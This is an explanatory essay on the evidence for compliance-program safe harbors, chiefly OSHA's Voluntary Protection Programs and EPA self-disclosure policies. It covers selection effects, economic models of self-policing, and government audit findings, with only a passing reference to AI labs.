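# Do Safe Harbors for Compliance Programs Reduce Harm? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Labs

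## What a compliance-program safe harbor is, and how to tell whether it works

A compliance-program safe harbor is a rule that gives a firm lighter legal treatment if it runs a compliance program, an internal system of policies, training, monitoring and correction intended to prevent violations or harm. This relief may be fewer inspections, an exemption from a rule, a lower penalty or protection from lawsuits. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has offered employers this kind of arrangement since 1982. State legislatures have since added similar safe harbors to cybersecurity law, and some legislators now propose them for AI developers.

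Supporters expect firms to build better controls to earn the relief. Skeptics suspect that firms with already good records sign up and get the relief without changing anything. Either way, members will have less harm than non-members, so a lower rate among members doesn't show which side is right.

The evidence suggests that safe harbors reduce harm at some firms. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed industrial facilities that reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in return for reduced penalties. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals at those facilities fell by 20% relative to similar facilities, even though inspections fell by 17%, but only facilities with already clean records improved. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no evidence for EPA's sweeping claims about what its "flagship"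 voluntary program had achieved. Members of such programs often look safer than other firms because they were safer before they joined. The evidence of improvement is weakest for firms with poor records, which have the most harm to prevent.

### The program and the relief

The best-known American definition of a compliance program comes from criminal law. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), an organization must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and obedience to the law. The program must be "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced so that the program is generally effective". OSHA's definition for workplaces is more concrete. Its required elements include management leadership, worker participation, a search for hazards, measures to control them, training,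 and coordination with contractors. Both definitions leave room for cosmetic compliance, in which a program exists on paper but does little to change conduct. Toffel and Short stress that regulators have trouble telling cosmetic programs from effective ones, because most of what matters happens inside the firm, where regulators can't see it.

Relief takes four forms:

- **Fewer inspections.** OSHA takes approved workplaces off its list for programmed inspections, the ones it schedules by its own plan and not in response to an accident or complaint.
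- **Exemption from a rule.** EPA let some members of Performance Track, its program for facilities with good environmental records, accumulate hazardous waste for longer than the regulations normally allow.
- **Lower penalties.** Under EPA's Audit Policy of 1995, a company that finds a violation of its own, reports it promptly and corrects it pays a reduced penalty or none.
- **Protection from lawsuits.** Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a business that keeps and follows a written cybersecurity program modeled on a recognized industry framework gains an affirmative defense, one that the business itself must raise and prove, against certain claims over a data breach.

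The protection is seldom complete. *A 2025 Cybersecurity Legal Safe Harbor Overview* (Henry and Weston, 2025) describes the state cybersecurity laws as potential protection against punitive damages. *Reducing Your Exposure*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that some firms may also escape class actions or broader tort claims, but that they still face regulators, contract claims and the duty to notify people of a breach. Some lawyers would not call such partial protection a "safe harbor". In Relias Media's *HIPAA Safe Harbor Offers Limited But Important Protection*, Kenneth Dort said that a typical safe harbor protects a firm from liability once it meets the conditions, while a 2021 law on health-data penalties gives only some protection in some circumstances. The broader definition is more useful for studying harm, because easing enforcement can change a firm's incentives even if the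 firm remains liable. The term also covers rules that protect outside researchers who test products for flaws, and online hosts whose users post unlawful material, but those rules raise different questions.

### From application to removal

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs show how a safe harbor works from start to finish. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), an employer applies and the regional office checks the workplace's inspection history. For full membership, the workplace needs a safety system with all the required elements and injury and illness rates below its industry's average. Within six months of the application's acceptance, a team visits to check whether the system works as described. The team may include OSHA-trained employees of other member companies.

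OSHA may take the workplace off its list for programmed inspections up to 75 days before the visit, so relief can start before approval. Inspectors still come after a death, a catastrophe or a formal complaint. Each member sends OSHA an evaluation of its own safety system every February, and OSHA re-evaluates members every three to five years. If a full member's three-year injury rate rises above the national average, the member and OSHA can draw up a two-year plan to lower it.

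OSHA can ask a member to withdraw because of a death, a falsified report or a persistently high injury rate. A member that refuses faces termination and has 30 days to appeal. Workplaces that leave the program return to the inspection list, and a workplace that OSHA terminated because of a death must wait three years to reapply.

In safe harbors against lawsuits, by contrast, screening comes after the harm. An Ohio business writes and follows its cybersecurity program without applying for approval, and a court examines the program only if a breach occurs and somebody sues. A weak program can therefore go unexamined for years.

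### Why a low harm rate among members proves little

An OSHA program that admits workplaces with below-average injury rates will tend to have members with below-average injury rates, even if membership does nothing to improve safety. Removing workplaces with worsening records also improves the average among the remaining members, even if none of them has become safer.

Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, note that managers with a strong personal commitment to the environment are more likely to enroll their facilities in a voluntary program, and that those facilities would probably pollute less even without it. A researcher can look up a plant's size and age but usually has no measure of its manager's commitment, which makes the effect of that commitment harder to detect.

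Large totals alone don't show that a program worked, either. EPA credited Performance Track members with cutting their water use by 2.87 billion gallons. John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already warned the agency in 2005 that its evaluations "must be careful not to confuse correlation with causation", as Coglianese and Nash recount. Members might have saved the same water anyway, so to credit the program with the savings, EPA needed an estimate of how much they would have saved without joining.

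### Splitting the gap

The difference in harm between non-members and members has three parts:

observed gap = selection effect + controls effect + relief effect

The selection effect is the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody had joined. The controls effect is the change in harm caused by the internal controls a firm adopts to qualify. The relief effect is the change in harm caused by relaxing outside oversight or liability. Each effect is positive in the equation when it makes members safer, so the relief effect is negative if relief leads to more injuries.

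Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Non-members have 10 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and members have 5.

| Group | Injuries per 1,000 workers | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 10 | |
| Members, had they never joined | 6 | Selection: 4 |
| Members with new controls and the old oversight | 4.5 | Controls: 1.5 |
| Members as they are, with new controls and relaxed oversight | 5 | Relief: −0.5 |

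The program prevents one in six injuries among its members, and selection explains 4 of the 5 points between their injury rate and that of other firms. An agency could still truthfully announce that members have half the injuries of other firms. If compliance were mostly cosmetic and the new controls prevented only 0.3 injuries per 1,000 workers, the members' rate would be 6.2, compared with 6 without the program. The program would then be doing net harm, even though members would still look much safer than non-members.

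Most studies of members can estimate only the combined effect of controls and relief, which in the example is a reduction of 1. The separate effects still matter for policy. If a legislature could require the controls and continue inspections, the rate would be 4.5, lower than the safe harbor's 5. If firms would adopt the controls only in exchange for relief, the choice is between 5 and 6, and the safe harbor is better.

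Inspecting member firms less often may also reduce harm elsewhere, because an inspector who no longer visits a safe plant has time for a dangerous one. Toffel and Short treat this redeployment as central to the case for easing scrutiny of cooperative firms. They cite a 1999 EPA document in which about half the states said they lacked the resources to meet their inspection commitments.

The benefit of redeployment goes to non-members, so a comparison of members with non-members misses it. Suppose the extra visits had lowered the non-members' rate from 10.2 to 10, and that non-members employed nine times as many workers as members. For every injury the program prevented among members, the redeployed inspectors would have prevented 1.8 among non-members, and none of that would have added to the five-point gap. But this benefit occurs only if the agency sends the inspectors to riskier firms.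 It might instead lose the positions to a budget cut, or spend the freed time running the program. According to Coglianese and Nash, Performance Track occupied about eighteen people at EPA headquarters, plus a coordinator in each of the ten regions.

### How researchers estimate what would have happened anyway

A matched comparison pairs each member with a non-member that was similar before the member joined. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of an imaginary Massachusetts law on electronics plants. The researcher pairs each Massachusetts plant with a Connecticut plant of the same size, takes the difference in pollution within each pair, and averages the differences. Exact matches are hard to find when there are many traits to match, so researchers often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a plant with given traits would come under the policy.

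Adjusting for differences between groups can change the answer a good deal. Bennear and Coglianese describe the economist Michael Greenstone's study of counties that came under stricter air-pollution rules. Sulfur dioxide fell faster in those counties than in others, but after Greenstone adjusted for differences such as income, employment and population, the rules accounted for only a small decrease that was generally not statistically significant. Matching can rule out explanations based on traits in the data, but not those based on unrecorded traits such as the manager's convictions.

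Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among members with the change among non-members, which accounts for some of what matching leaves out. In the invented example, future members might have had 7 injuries per 1,000 workers before the program began, and the other firms 11. Members' injury rate then fell by 2, to 5, while non-members' fell by 1, to 10. The non-members' decline shows what would probably have happened to everyone without the program, so the program's estimated effect is the remaining reduction of 1 injury per 1,000 workers. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, including unrecorded ones, and of any trend both groups share.

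This method fails when the groups would have diverged for other reasons. A new plant manager may fix the machinery and apply for membership in the same year, and the estimated effect of the program will then include the effect of the repairs. Toffel and Short combined the two approaches. They matched facilities on industry and on two years of inspections, violations and enforcement actions, then checked that toxic releases had followed similar trends in both groups before disclosure. Similar past trends make the assumption more believable, but they cannot prove that the trends would have stayed similar.

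Regression to the mean is a separate problem. Injury counts vary by chance, and an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a workplace has 200 workers and a long-run injury rate equal to its industry's average, 10 per 1,000 workers a year. It will average two injuries a year, but by chance it will have one or none in about two years out of five, and in those years it will look safer than its industry. If it joins a program on the basis of such a year, its injuries will probably rise afterward even if its safety hasn't changed. For the same reason, a firm that joins after a bad year will seem to improve. Averaging injury rates over several years reduces these chance variations.

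Careless matching can bring the problem back. Suppose that over the long run members average 6 injuries per 1,000 workers and non-members average 10. A researcher pairs a member with a non-member because both had a rate of 6 last year. The non-member probably had a lucky year, and its rate will probably rise back toward 10. The program will then seem to have held the member's injuries down.

Randomization addresses all of this at once. If an agency chose members by lottery from qualified applicants, the winners and losers would differ beforehand only by chance, in management as well as equipment, and lucky years would be about as common in both groups. In 2004, Bennear and Coglianese thought such experiments were rare, if they existed at all, in environmental policy. To approximate one in a voluntary program, they suggest that the agency invite a random sample of facilities and that researchers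 use the invitations to estimate the effect on those that joined because they were invited. This estimate doesn't cover facilities that would have joined anyway or would never join. A membership lottery also measures only the combined effect of controls and relief. To measure the effect of relief alone, an agency would have to randomize the inspections or penalties themselves.

No study design helps if relief changes how harm is measured. Inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations, so citations can fall at exempt firms even if safety does not improve. Toffel and Short's count of toxic releases is less affected by this problem, because facilities above certain size and chemical-use thresholds must report their releases whether or not they are inspected. But the facilities supply those figures themselves, and the firms whose reports matter most to such a study are the ones regulators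 have begun to check less often.

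## What economic theory predicts about who joins and what they do

A firm can usually find its own violations more easily than a regulator can, because its managers know the machinery, keep the records and can question the staff. But looking for violations also creates evidence that prosecutors can use against the firm. Safe harbors offer relief partly so that firms aren't afraid to look. Economists have modeled this bargain in several ways, and their predictions about who joins and whether harm falls depend largely on how much the regulator or court can see.

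### Why a firm might choose not to look

US law traditionally holds a firm liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whatever precautions the firm took. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, divide a firm's responses into prevention and policing. Prevention, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse or a different bonus scheme, makes wrongdoing harder or less rewarding. Policing, which includes monitoring, investigating and reporting, makes punishment more likely. This strict liability encourages prevention, because a firm that pays for all the harm has reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it. But it can discourage policing, because the evidence a firm gathers about its employees also exposes the firm to liability. Arlen described this "perverse" effect in 1994.

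In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them. The government detects each wrong with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore not monitor, even though monitoring would prevent two of the five wrongs. A bigger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

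A firm that would otherwise avoid monitoring has a reason to do it if proper monitoring exempts it from fines. The exemption also makes the firm's threats to its own staff more believable. For example, brokers may know that their employer records their calls but doubt that anyone listens. Under strict liability they have good reason to doubt it, because once the threat has frightened them into behaving, the employer saves money by not listening. If the employer's penalty depends on whether it really monitors, it still has a reason to listen.

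Arlen and Kraakman still don't recommend letting such a firm off entirely. A firm that pays nothing for the remaining harm has too little reason to prevent it, and will do too much of the business that causes it. They propose a high default penalty and a lower but still substantial one for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection.

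Suppose each wrong in their example does $1 million of harm. A firm that monitors pays $2 million for each wrong the government detects, so it expects to pay $3 million for its three wrongs, which equals the harm they do. With a default penalty of $5 million, a firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay $5 million. The firm will monitor if monitoring costs less than $2 million, the harm from the two wrongs it would prevent. The default penalty may have to be higher to get the firm to report what it finds. If the government would discover a concealed wrong one time in five, a firm that would pay $2 million if it reported the wrong will conceal it unless the default penalty is at least $10 million.

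By this standard, a safe harbor that removes all liability goes too far, except where the market already makes firms pay for the harm they do, for example through lost customers. In their formal results, Arlen and Kraakman also assume that courts can accurately determine how much policing a firm should have done. They expect courts to do this fairly often, since a judge can check, for instance, whether a brokerage's library of tapes is complete, but they concede that human effort is harder to assess than equipment. They argue that even a poorly specified duty to monitor would produce some monitoring at firms that would otherwise do none.

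### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask when an offender will confess. In their model an agency examines each party with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on any violator it finds. A violator that reports itself pays *r* instead, and the agency doesn't examine it. Reporting is worthwhile if

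r ≤ p × s

With a one-in-ten chance of examination and a $1 million penalty, a firm will report if doing so costs $100,000 or less.

If the agency charges $100,000, a violation costs the firm the same on average as before, so the same firms commit violations. Enforcement costs less because the agency examines fewer firms. If 200 of 1,000 firms commit violations and report them, the agency examines a tenth of the remaining 800, or 80, instead of 100. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they exchange a small chance of a large penalty for a certain, smaller one. Harm falls only if the agency uses its savings to deter more violations. If it charges less than $100,000, violations become cheaper and more firms will commit them.

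The bargain works only if firms know about their own violations and the agency keeps examining firms that report nothing. If the chance of examination dropped to one in twenty, a violator that stayed silent would pay $50,000 on average, so no firm would pay $100,000 to confess. Kaplow and Shavell added that the discount must be largest where detection is least likely, and they thought actual discounts were often too small. Toffel and Short reviewed earlier studies and found that companies mostly come forward when they fear regulators will catch them.

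*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) summarizes several theoretical extensions by the economist Robert Innes. Firms that report a violation also clean it up, whereas firms that don't report do so only if inspectors find it, so self-reporting can be worthwhile even if the agency saves nothing. Firms that plan to report also have less reason to spend money on hiding violations. And if some violators are easier to catch than others, the easiest to catch are the ones that report. A disclosure program may therefore attract firms that are unusually likely to be caught, which aren't necessarily the most careful.

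Stafford's model includes the decision whether to comply. Some invented numbers illustrate how a lower fine can affect that decision. A facility that doesn't invest in compliance has a 50% chance of a violation, inspectors find 40% of violations, and a facility that is caught pays $100,000 in fines and cleanup. Not investing therefore costs $20,000 on average, so a facility will comply if doing so costs $15,000 but not if it costs $25,000.

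The agency now offers a fine of $10,000, again including cleanup, for violations that a facility finds through an audit and reports. The audit costs $5,000, so auditing and reporting cost $10,000 on average, less than any other choice for either facility. The facility that used to comply stops investing in compliance and relies on finding violations afterward, while the one that used to neglect the rules starts finding and correcting its violations. Whether total harm falls depends on how many facilities of each kind there are and how much of the damage a cleanup can undo.

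Stafford concludes that lower fines cannot increase initial compliance unless inspections or the original fines change too. She expects little effect on deliberate violations because a facility doesn't need an audit to discover them, and complying is usually cheaper than paying for the cleanup and the reduced fine.

### Fewer inspections for firms that monitor themselves

Toffel and Short describe a model by John Maxwell and Christopher Decker in which a regulator credibly offers to inspect a firm less often if the firm invests in monitoring itself. The firm pays for environmental audits or better equipment maintenance, which improves its compliance. The regulator then keeps its promise because it has less reason to inspect a firm that seldom breaks the rules. In this model, the controls effect described earlier is positive.

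Maxwell and Decker assume that the regulator observes the firm's investment perfectly. Toffel and Short object that regulators have difficulty telling cosmetic programs from effective ones. Some firms may also sincerely try to monitor themselves but lack the competence. If a regulator can see only a firm's written procedures, the firm can earn fewer inspections just by writing them.

The safest firms won't always want to identify themselves, either. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that when an industry expects new regulation, a firm that can comply cheaply may hold back from ambitious self-regulation, because it would reveal the firm's low costs and could make it a target for strict enforcement under the new rules. Some careful firms may therefore stay out of a program, which would make the selection effect smaller than skeptics expect.

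### When membership identifies careful firms

Regulators who can't see how good a firm's controls are may still learn something from its decision to join. Toffel and Short apply signalling theory, which economists developed to explain how sellers convince buyers of a quality the buyers can't observe. A signal separates good firms from bad ones only if it is "too costly to fake". Joining a safe harbor must therefore cost a careful firm less than the relief is worth to it, and cost a careless firm more than the relief is worth to it.

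Agencies often make their programs easy to join in order to attract members, which makes membership a weaker signal. EPA promoted WasteWise, a voluntary waste-reduction program, as free and flexible, and a company only had to complete a brief online registration to take part. A regulator can learn very little about a company from its membership in such a program. Toffel and Short think that disclosure under EPA's Audit Policy is a better signal than most because it is more burdensome for a firm.

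Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that firms can easily mimic the features that courts and agencies use to recognize an effective program. A firm can have a written code, training, audits and a hotline, and still promote the managers who bring in the most money by breaking the rules. Courts find it especially hard to judge a program's effectiveness after something has gone wrong.

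Krawiec expects two kinds of damage. Firms that profit from misconduct can reduce their liability and look respectable without stopping it. Honest firms waste money on extra procedures, because some employee of a large firm will eventually break the law and the firm will then need the standard features to avoid a harsh penalty. She also argues that the standards may stay weak because legislators leave terms such as "effective" vague, and much of the work of defining them falls to the regulated firms and to the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but she worries that the law gives much the same credit to those who aren't.

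Krawiec disagrees with Arlen and Kraakman mainly about what an outsider can verify. That probably varies by control. A court can more easily establish whether a firm recorded every call than whether its investigators asked hard questions. A safe harbor should therefore work better if relief depends on controls that leave reliable records than on a general judgment that the program was reasonable.

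### How often must someone detect a fake?

Some invented numbers show how the choice to join depends on detection. Relief is worth 100 to any firm. A real program costs a careful firm 60, after subtracting any savings from having fewer accidents. It costs a careless firm 150, because that firm has more to fix. A cosmetic program costs either firm 10. With probability *q*, the regulator or a court detects a cosmetic program, and the firm then loses the relief and pays a penalty of 200. For now, nobody mistakes a real program for a cosmetic one. The expected gain from faking is

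100(1 − q) − 200q − 10 = 90 − 300q

A real program gains a careful firm 40 and loses a careless firm 50. Staying out gains nothing.

| Chance of detecting a fake | Gain from faking | Careful firms | Careless firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | Fake | Fake |
| 0.20 | 30 | Real program | Fake |
| 0.35 | −15 | Real program | Stay out |

Careful firms switch from faking to a real program when *q* passes 1/6, where faking gains them only 40. Careless firms stop faking at *q* = 0.30, where it gains them nothing.

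Below 1/6, every firm joins and none improves its controls, so the program only relaxes oversight. Between 1/6 and 0.30, careful firms improve their controls, but careless firms get the same relief for doing nothing. Above 0.30, membership identifies careful firms, but the careless firms outside are no safer than before unless the regulator redirects inspections to them. The improvement among careful firms also assumes that a real program costs them money overall. If it saved them money, they would run one without a safe harbor, and the lower harm among members would be entirely a selection effect.

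Making the relief more generous moves both thresholds:

| Value of relief | Careful firms fake below | Careless firms fake below | Careless firms above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Stay out |
| 140 | 0.15 | 0.38 | Stay out |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.35 | Real program |

As relief becomes more valuable, careful firms become less willing to fake a program, because they can get the relief honestly and have more to lose. Careless firms at first become more willing to fake one, because they would otherwise get nothing. Once relief is worth more than 150, a real program is worthwhile even for them. When relief is worth 200 and detection is above 0.35, every firm builds real controls. Membership then no longer distinguishes careful firms from careless ones, but the program improves controls at the firms with the most harm to prevent. However, the regulator has also relaxed oversight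 of those firms, and a negative relief effect could cancel the gain.

Relief can also be too small. If the relief were worth only 50, a careful firm would lose 10 by running a real program, so only fakers would join, and even they would stay out once *q* passed 0.16.

A regulator that can't check often could raise the penalty instead. With relief at 100 and a penalty of 800, careless firms stop faking once the chance of detection reaches only 10%. Arlen and Kraakman warn that very large penalties fail against firms that can't pay them. Large penalties also do more harm to careful firms if the regulator sometimes mistakes a real program for a cosmetic one and imposes the full penalty. Careful firms lose by joining if this happens more than 13% of the time with a penalty of 200, or more than about 4% of the time with a penalty of 800.

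Relief can also make cosmetic programs harder to detect. Suppose routine inspections would expose a cosmetic program with probability 0.35, which is enough to keep careless firms out when relief is worth 100. If the regulator rewards members by halving inspections, and that halves the probability to 0.175, careless firms will join with cosmetic programs. A regulator that offers fewer inspections therefore needs another way to test members' controls, and the testers need a reason to report what they find.

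## Comparisons with industry averages: workplaces exempt from routine inspections

Under OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), firms monitor themselves and OSHA inspects them less in return. OSHA's main evidence for the program is that members' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But OSHA accepts workplaces partly because their rates are low, so the gap doesn't show how many injuries membership prevents. Audits in 2009 and 2013 also found that many of the rates contained errors and that OSHA kept members whose records had worsened.

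### What OSHA checks

Almost all VPP members are at the Star level, which is for workplaces that OSHA considers able to control hazards on their own. Workplaces whose safety systems still need improvement, including some with above-average injury rates, can join at the Merit level and have two years to reach the Star standard.

OSHA judges applicants by two injury rates. The first, the total case rate, is the number of recordable nonfatal injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. The second counts only cases in which the worker missed days, did restricted work or was moved to another job. Under OSHA's 2026 manual, a Star applicant averages each rate over three years, and both must be below the industry average. The applicant can pick whichever industry average from the last three years is easiest to beat. Its safety system must also have worked well for at least a year, and any union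 at the site must support the application or at least not oppose it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the first visit in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). The visit usually lasts about four days and involves three to five OSHA staff, who walk through the workplace, interview employees and recalculate the injury rates from the site's records. A site can pass off a cosmetic program as a real one more easily in a written application than during such a visit. But the visit isn't an enforcement inspection. The site has up to 90 days to fix the hazards the team finds, and OSHA can take enforcement action over what the team saw only if the head of the agency approves.

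### What the 53% gap includes

OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 member sites outside construction, with more than 308,000 workers. On average, their total case rates were 53% below their industries' rates, and their rates of the more serious cases were 59% below. At 479 sites, nobody had a recordable injury all year. OSHA estimates that members "avoided" 3,605 injuries that they would have had at their industries' rates.

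That estimate counts the whole gap as avoided injuries, with no allowance for selection. But 997 of the 1,006 sites were at the Star level, which requires below-average injury rates for entry. Only two were at the Merit level, so the program has very few sites of the kind that would have the most room to improve.

The gap has also hardly changed. OSHA officials put it at about 50% in 2009, and the agency used 52% in 2012. Membership in the federal program rose from 1,543 sites at the end of 2008 to about 1,834 in fiscal year 2012, then apparently fell, as OSHA's 2024 figures cover 1,056 sites, including 50 in construction. The gap could stay steady as membership changes because the entry rule selects safe workplaces, or because the program prevents the same share of injuries every year.

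Members report their own rates. OSHA says it reviews and confirms them, but a site that reports a high rate risks losing its membership. Some employees told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. The 2026 manual still allows bonus schemes based on injury numbers as long as they don't discourage reporting, which is hard for a visiting team to check. But if members keep better records than other firms, they will record injuries that other firms miss, and the true gap will be larger than the reported one.

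Neither rate counts deaths, and both give a cut that needs stitches the same weight as a severe burn if both injuries keep the worker off the job. This matters most at the 277 members that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Their total case rates were 64% below average, but a plant can go years without an ordinary injury and still be at risk of an explosion.

### How luck helps small sites qualify

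Suppose an industry averages 3 injuries a year per 100 workers. A site with 50 workers and an average injury rate can expect 1.5 injuries a year, or 4.5 over three years. It qualifies if it has four or fewer in those three years, which has about a 53% chance of happening. The table gives the chance of qualifying for safer and more dangerous sites, assuming that injuries occur independently and the industry average stays at 3.

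| Site's long-run injuries per 100 workers | Chance that a 50-worker site qualifies | Chance that a 500-worker site qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 99% |
| 3 | 53% | 48% |
| 4 | 29% | 2% |

Three years of records are enough to keep out nearly all large sites whose rates are a third above average, but more than a quarter of small sites with the same rate would get in.

The average 50-worker sites that qualify will have averaged about 2.9 injuries each over the three years, a rate of 1.9 per 100 workers, so they look 36% safer than their industry when they join. Their rate will then probably return to 3, even though nothing about the sites has changed. An average site of this size also has a 22% chance of no injuries in any single year, so some of the 479 clean records in 2024 were probably luck.

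OSHA has a rule for small sites because one or two injuries could otherwise disqualify them. Eligible sites with fewer than 250 workers can leave out the worst of their last four years. In the example, this raises the share of average 50-worker sites that qualify from 53% to 79%. The rule helps safe sites that had one bad year, but it also makes the test much weaker. It affects a large part of the program, since GAO found that the share of members with up to 100 workers grew from 28% in 2003 to 39% in 2008.

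Luck can't explain the whole 53% gap. The luck that helped a site qualify doesn't last, so long-standing members whose rates stay low are probably safer than average for their industries. It remains unclear whether VPP made them safer.

### Injury rates before and after joining

OSHA paid for a study of how members' rates changed over time. Simon, Wells and Abraham (2005), of the polling firm Gallup, sent a questionnaire to 834 federal member sites asking for their injury records from the five years before they joined. OSHA supplied the rates for the years afterward. The table shows total cases per 100 workers.

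| Time | All sites | Under 100 workers | 100–499 workers | 500 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before approval | 6.36 | 8.39 | 7.15 | 4.22 |
| One year before | 2.94 | 3.18 | 3.02 | 2.56 |
| One year after | 3.73 | 4.73 | 3.63 | 2.45 |
| Five years after | 3.10 | 3.52 | 2.21 | 1.61 |

The average rate more than halved in the three years before approval, then rose by 27%. Rates rose by about half at small sites and by a fifth at medium ones, and fell slightly at large ones. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because chance affects rates most at small sites. But the groups before and after approval were not identical, and the later figures for small sites come from only 19 workplaces.

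Simon and colleagues explained the earlier rise and fall differently. They thought that sites preparing to apply first recorded more injuries because they kept better records, and then had fewer because their safety systems improved. If so, much of the controls effect comes before approval, and a study that started when a site joined would miss it. However, the steepest fall, between the fourth and third years before approval, comes from comparing 66 sites with 218, because applicants had to submit only three years of records and only a minority supplied more. The study also did not include non-members, whose rates may have been falling too.

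GAO concluded that the study couldn't demonstrate the program's effect. Only 34% of the sites had completed the questionnaire, nobody had checked their data, and two-thirds of the study's report concerned members' mentoring and outreach. OSHA officials accepted these limitations but planned no further evaluation, because they considered members' low injury rates the best measure of success. That reasoning is circular, since OSHA uses low rates to choose the members.

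### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed the files of 184 randomly chosen Star sites and OSHA's summary of members' rates for 2007. Twelve percent of member sites had at least one three-year rate above the industry average. One site had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had exceeded its industry's average in each of the previous four years and was still at the Star level.

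The reported rates were often wrong. GAO compared them with the rates OSHA's visiting teams had calculated for the same periods, and found discrepancies at 35% of the sampled sites that had data for both. One site had reported a rate of zero when the correct figure was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional offices hadn't obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they couldn't fully verify the rates. GAO didn't say how many of the errors made sites look safer than they were.

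OSHA was also trying to expand the program at the time. Its national office set each region a target for new members, which gave officials less reason to turn away doubtful applicants. Total membership, including programs run by the states, more than doubled from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported similar problems. It found that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13%, had above-average injury rates or citations for violating safety standards. Of these, 157 had above-average rates, 108 for three years and 49 for two. OSHA could let such a site stay in the program for up to six years, because it waited three or four years before acting and then allowed two more for improvement. Of the 108 sites with three years of above-average rates, OSHA had placed 75 on improvement plans, and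 five had withdrawn. For the other 28, OSHA either had no record of action or admitted that it hadn't imposed the required plan.

The other 79 members had received citations after inspections prompted by deaths, catastrophic injuries, complaints or referrals. OSHA's VPP staff made follow-up visits to only about a third of them, and 55 stayed in the program with no change in status.

The auditors also compared the injury rates in OSHA's national list with those in its visiting teams' reports for 63 members. For 38 of them, the two rates differed by half or more. The auditors didn't choose this sample to represent the whole program, and officials said that timing explained some of the differences. But OSHA based its claim that members' rates were 52% below average on the same list. Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head, made the claim in congressional testimony and said that the agency was "very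 proud of VPP" (ISHN, *Deputy Assistant Secretary testifies on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2012).

OSHA called the 13% figure misleading. In its reply to the Inspector General, it argued that an above-average injury rate doesn't prove that a site is failing to protect its workers, especially at a small business, where rates vary widely from year to year. In the earlier example, a 50-worker site whose long-run rate is a third below average will still exceed the average in 18% of three-year periods, so OSHA would be wrong to expel every site with a high rate.

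However, the same argument weakens OSHA's evidence for the program, since chance also helps ordinary sites join. Chance will make improvement plans look effective too, because they start after unusually bad years.

### Deaths at member sites

GAO identified 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA put five of the sites on a one-year conditional status, and five withdrew. OSHA let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, and hadn't yet reviewed the other three because its investigations were still open. One site that stayed had three separate fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious and one concerning its injury records.

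The deaths don't show that member sites were more dangerous than others. GAO's figures imply that the federal program covered about half a million workers on average over those years, so roughly one worker per 100,000 died each year. The national rate in 2007 was about four per 100,000, though it includes jobs such as farming and fishing that are rare in VPP. GAO also found one death that OSHA's regional offices had left off their list, so they may have missed others.

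OSHA seldom removed a member after a death. The theory discussed earlier depends on a firm losing its relief if its program turns out to be cosmetic. A death gives OSHA its clearest reason to check, yet more than half of the sites kept their membership without any interim change. GAO found no record in the VPP files that the program's staff had reassessed these sites' safety systems. In May 2013 OSHA tightened its policy so that a member's status becomes inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection.

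### The 2026 changes and the value of the exemption

OSHA revised the program again in 2026. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*, a directive that took effect on June 16 replaced one from January 2020 and increased the required elements of a safety system from four to seven. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old list already included management leadership, employee involvement, hazard analysis, hazard control and training. Only program evaluation and coordination with contractors are new headings, and members already had to evaluate their systems every year.

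The directive also creates two honors, VPP Elite for current members with at least 15 consecutive years at the Star level and VPP Emeritus for former members with at least 25. Both have other criteria. Luck affects a 15-year record less than a three-year one, so Elite status should be a better sign of a safe workplace than ordinary membership. But it would be an even worse basis for measuring the program's effect, because sites that did badly will have dropped out long before qualifying.

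The Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association supports the new rules, which its chairperson, Terry J. Schulte, called "another step forward" in Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs*. Supporters also point to benefits beyond injury rates. Some employees told GAO that VPP had improved cooperation between workers, managers and OSHA, and that it had led one site to fix hazards that workers had complained about for years. Members that answered the questionnaire from Simon and colleagues said they had advised 544 other sites in 2004, half of them outside their own companies. If this advice prevented injuries at non-members, a comparison with industry averages would understate the program's benefits.

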